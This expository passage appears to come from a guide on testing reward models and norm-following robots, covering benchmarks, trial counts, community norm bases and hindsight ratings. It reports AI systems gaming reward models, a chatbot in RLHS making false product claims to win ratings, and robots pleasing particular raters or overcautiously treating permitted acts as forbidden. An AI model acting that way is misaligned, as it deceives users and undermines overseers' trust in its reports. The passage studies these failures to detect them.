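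*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that how well benchmark scores predict the quality of a language model's answers depends on how the developer uses the reward model. The benchmark has 1,865 requests, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. The researchers first had a language model write 16 answers to each request in a separate set of tests, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers kept.

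Malik and colleagues then used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO. The lowest benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good systems. Some top-scoring reward models helped little because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. They conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training.

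One likely reason is that training uses the reward model on different material. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that during training it scores only the system's own answers to the training requests, which may be quite unlike those in the benchmark. Some of the reward model's errors also matter more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrongly scoring an answer the system hardly ever gives has almost no effect, and that underrating a mediocre answer can help by keeping training from getting stuck on it. Weighting errors by the harm they do usually improved the benchmark's predictions, though some remained weak.

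A reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and the model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. Two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. A system trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse, although the reward rose steadily for both. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

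Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated with the trained system's performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. Counting a choice as correct only if the reason was also sound raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The contrast is probably exaggerated, because the comparison seems to include only seven reward models, and on one benchmark their accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, which leaves little variation to correlate with performance. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other reasons matched them.

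Benchmarks predict a trained system's performance better when they resemble its intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the predictions of two benchmarks for 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained systems' performance, while scores on a cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models against individual users' criteria, also reports that its benchmark predicts performance better than others do. A developer teaching norms for a lift should therefore write test cases about that lift.

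RewardBench 2 includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and checks that the reward model's scores differ more between right and wrong answers than among the right ones. This check is worth copying because it would also show whether a robot has learned that yielding and asking are both acceptable.

### Watching a second score

During training, developers can track a score that the training doesn't use. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical experiment that trained a system on checklists of criteria. The training score and an independent score rose together until about step 240, when the independent score peaked at 31.2% and began to decline, while the training score kept rising to 72%. In *SeekJudge* (2026), which concerns programs that operate a computer, the pass rate according to one reward model rose by 30.1 percentage points during training,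 but the pass rate on a rule-based check of the same attempts rose by only 5.1.

The second score needs to cover bad behaviour too. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) shows reward models for robots giving rising scores throughout a video, even in the frames where the robot fails. A test set of only competent robots would not reveal this scoring error.

### A procedure for the lift

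A test of norms can follow five steps:

1. List the situations the robot will meet. The features in the ratings are a start, but incident reports and people who work in the building will supply others, such as the paramedic with a stretcher.
2. Mark the situations where rival norms require different acts. Norms A, B and C agree in only four of the twelve lift situations, so most trials should go to the other eight.
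3. Test what the trained robot does there, as well as how the reward model scores it. Vary details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the robot apologises.
4. Count violations separately from completed deliveries, as Hsiung and colleagues did in their grid study, and divide them by the number of trials in which the norm applied. Three violations in 300 trips look like 1%, but if only 20 of those trips brought the norm into play, the rate is 15%. Also count how often the robot waits when it is free to go, because a robot that never moves will never push in.
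5. Have people who didn't train the robot judge its behaviour. They should answer separately, without knowing which version they are watching, and include people the norm protects. Ask whether the act was wrong, not whether they liked it.

Fresh judges can still share the trainers' mistaken beliefs about the robot. They may also disagree with each other, in which case the developer should report the split.

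### How many trials

If the robot violates a norm in a share p of trials, the chance that n independent trials all pass without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation when the true rate is 5%, a tester needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

so 59 trials are enough. A rate of 10% would take 29 trials, 2% would take 149, and 1% would take 299. Dividing 3 by the rate gives a good approximation.

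The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If the robot always does the same thing in the same scene, running that scene 59 times counts as one trial. The calculation also assumes that the violation rate stays the same during the test and that the judges notice every violation. If they miss one in five, a true rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the tester needs 74 trials instead of 59.

The 5% is an average over the mix of situations the tester draws from. If 59 trials are spread evenly over the eight disputed situations, each gets about seven, and the tester would miss a 5% violation rate confined to one situation about 70% of the time. Running 59 trials in each situation takes 472 trials, which is easy in simulation but slow at a real lift.

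Rare kinds of people cause the same difficulty. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to treat 2% of its users badly, and a random sample of 59 users would have a 30% chance of including no one from that group. Testers who suspect that such a group exists should recruit its members deliberately.

A run of 59 trials without a violation is good evidence that the violation rate is below 5%, but the rate may not be zero. Whether 5% is low enough depends on the norm. People might tolerate a curt tone on one trip in twenty, but not a stretcher blocked that often.

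### Building the test from the community's norms

Researchers can decide which norms the test should cover by using a method that Malle and colleagues proposed in 2020. They choose the robot's role and the places where it will work, then ask some community members to list norms for each place and others to judge whether particular norms apply there. They use training manuals and interviews to fill gaps. The result is a Starting Norm Base, a provisional table of which actions each context requires or forbids, and how strongly.

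A program without a body then plays a Norm Learning Game with people from the community. For example, they tell it that it is at a hospital's front desk and has to take medication to a patient. It proposes a sequence of actions, and they correct it. Malle and colleagues distinguish three mistakes that call for different corrections: misidentifying the context, overlooking a norm and misjudging a norm's strength. If a robot walks into a patient's room unannounced, the correction "you should announce yourself first" is useful only if the robot knew it was entering a patient's room.

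The researchers revise the norm base and repeat the game, moving from text to virtual reality. They would deploy a physical robot only after these evaluations showed that it followed the norms reliably and that people could trust it. Mistakes in a virtual hospital hurt no one, so people can see and correct violations that a robot would seldom encounter in a well-behaved community.

By 2020 the researchers had carried out the first stage on a small scale. Eighty people listed norms, and another 100 judged whether given norms applied to a scene. The judges recognised more than 90% of the prescriptions that belonged to the scene, but also accepted about half of those taken from other scenes. They were slower to judge prohibitions and worse at telling which ones belonged, so a norm base probably needs more checking on what is forbidden. The researchers had designed the remaining stages but not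 yet run a full test. Chi and Malle's later healthcare study, in which people taught a simulated robot, resembles the game but doesn't test the whole cycle.

The design also has the same people teach and evaluate the robot. The robot could learn to satisfy its regular teachers without learning the community's norms, so a developer who uses the method should keep some community members out of the game until the final test.

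### Asking again when the results are known

Even an independent judge may be wrong about an act whose consequences haven't appeared yet. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this problem in *RLHS* with 200 people and two shopping chatbots. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but the products' features were hidden, so the person had to ask a chatbot about them. The person decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

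One chatbot had trained on immediate judgements, and the other on judgements made after a language model simulated what would happen to the customer. In the table, usefulness is −1 for buying something unsuitable, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | Usefulness | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
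| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Judgements in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings did not distinguish the chatbots, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. Liang and colleagues explain that a chatbot can raise a customer's expectations by claiming that a product has 8K resolution, but it can't change the product. Judging after the outcome removes the reward for the false claim. The purchases were imaginary, though, and customers learned the truth within minutes. A language model also supplied the training judgements, so the researchers tested the finished chatbots on people but did not train them on people's hindsight.

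Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, propose asking people to rate a chatbot's advice again after they have used it in their own lives. Their browser extension, BITE, asks people for a rating after a conversation about a topic such as travel or shopping. When a related email arrives, perhaps a booking confirmation, BITE shows them the conversation and asks for another rating.

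Eight people tried BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and obtained second ratings for 71 of them, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings fell in 32 cases and rose in eight. Relying on the chatbot's answer, one participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

The trial shows that the software can collect second ratings, but it is weak evidence about how opinions change. Trust was the only one of five qualities with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and with five tests the chance of getting such a result by luck is roughly one in five. The email only suggests that the person may have acted on the advice. The researchers also could not rule out hindsight bias, people's tendency to think afterwards that they should have known. Nobody retrained a model on the new ratings to test whether they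 would teach it better behaviour.

Hindsight helps judges rate honesty, because a false claim often comes to light later. But a robot that correctly yields may deliver an urgent letter too late, and a judge who knows this may blame it for following the norm. Testers should therefore keep the ratings made with and without hindsight and find out why they differ.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next check |
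|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while an independent score stalls or falls | The system is exploiting errors in the reward model | Have people judge the highest-scoring recent behaviour |
| The reward model predicts held-out ratings well, but the robot violates norms in service | The test ratings have the same gaps as the training ratings | Test situations where rival norms differ |
| The reward model chooses correctly but gives an irrelevant reason | A spurious feature accompanied approval | Change that feature and nothing else |
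| The robot repeats a praised step and doesn't finish | Positive reward cycle | Add up the feedback for one complete loop |
| Ratings decline although behaviour looks the same | Bored raters, or raters who now expect more | Show old and new clips to fresh judges in random order |
| Similar cases get conflicting ratings | Hidden context, careless raters or real disagreement | Repeat some cases with the same raters and ask what differed |
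| The robot behaves well with some people and badly with others | It has learned who rewards what | Keep the situation fixed and change only the person |
| Good behaviour disappears when the wording or format changes | Training tied the behaviour to a cue | Rephrase the request and vary the format |
| Approval is high at first and falls later | Flattery, false claims or consequences that nobody foresaw | Compare the claims with the outcomes |
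| Violations are rare, but so are deliveries | The robot treats permitted acts as forbidden | Test cases where it is free to go first |
| The test finds no violations | The robot learned the norm, or the test was too small or too easy | Count the independent trials in which the norm applied |
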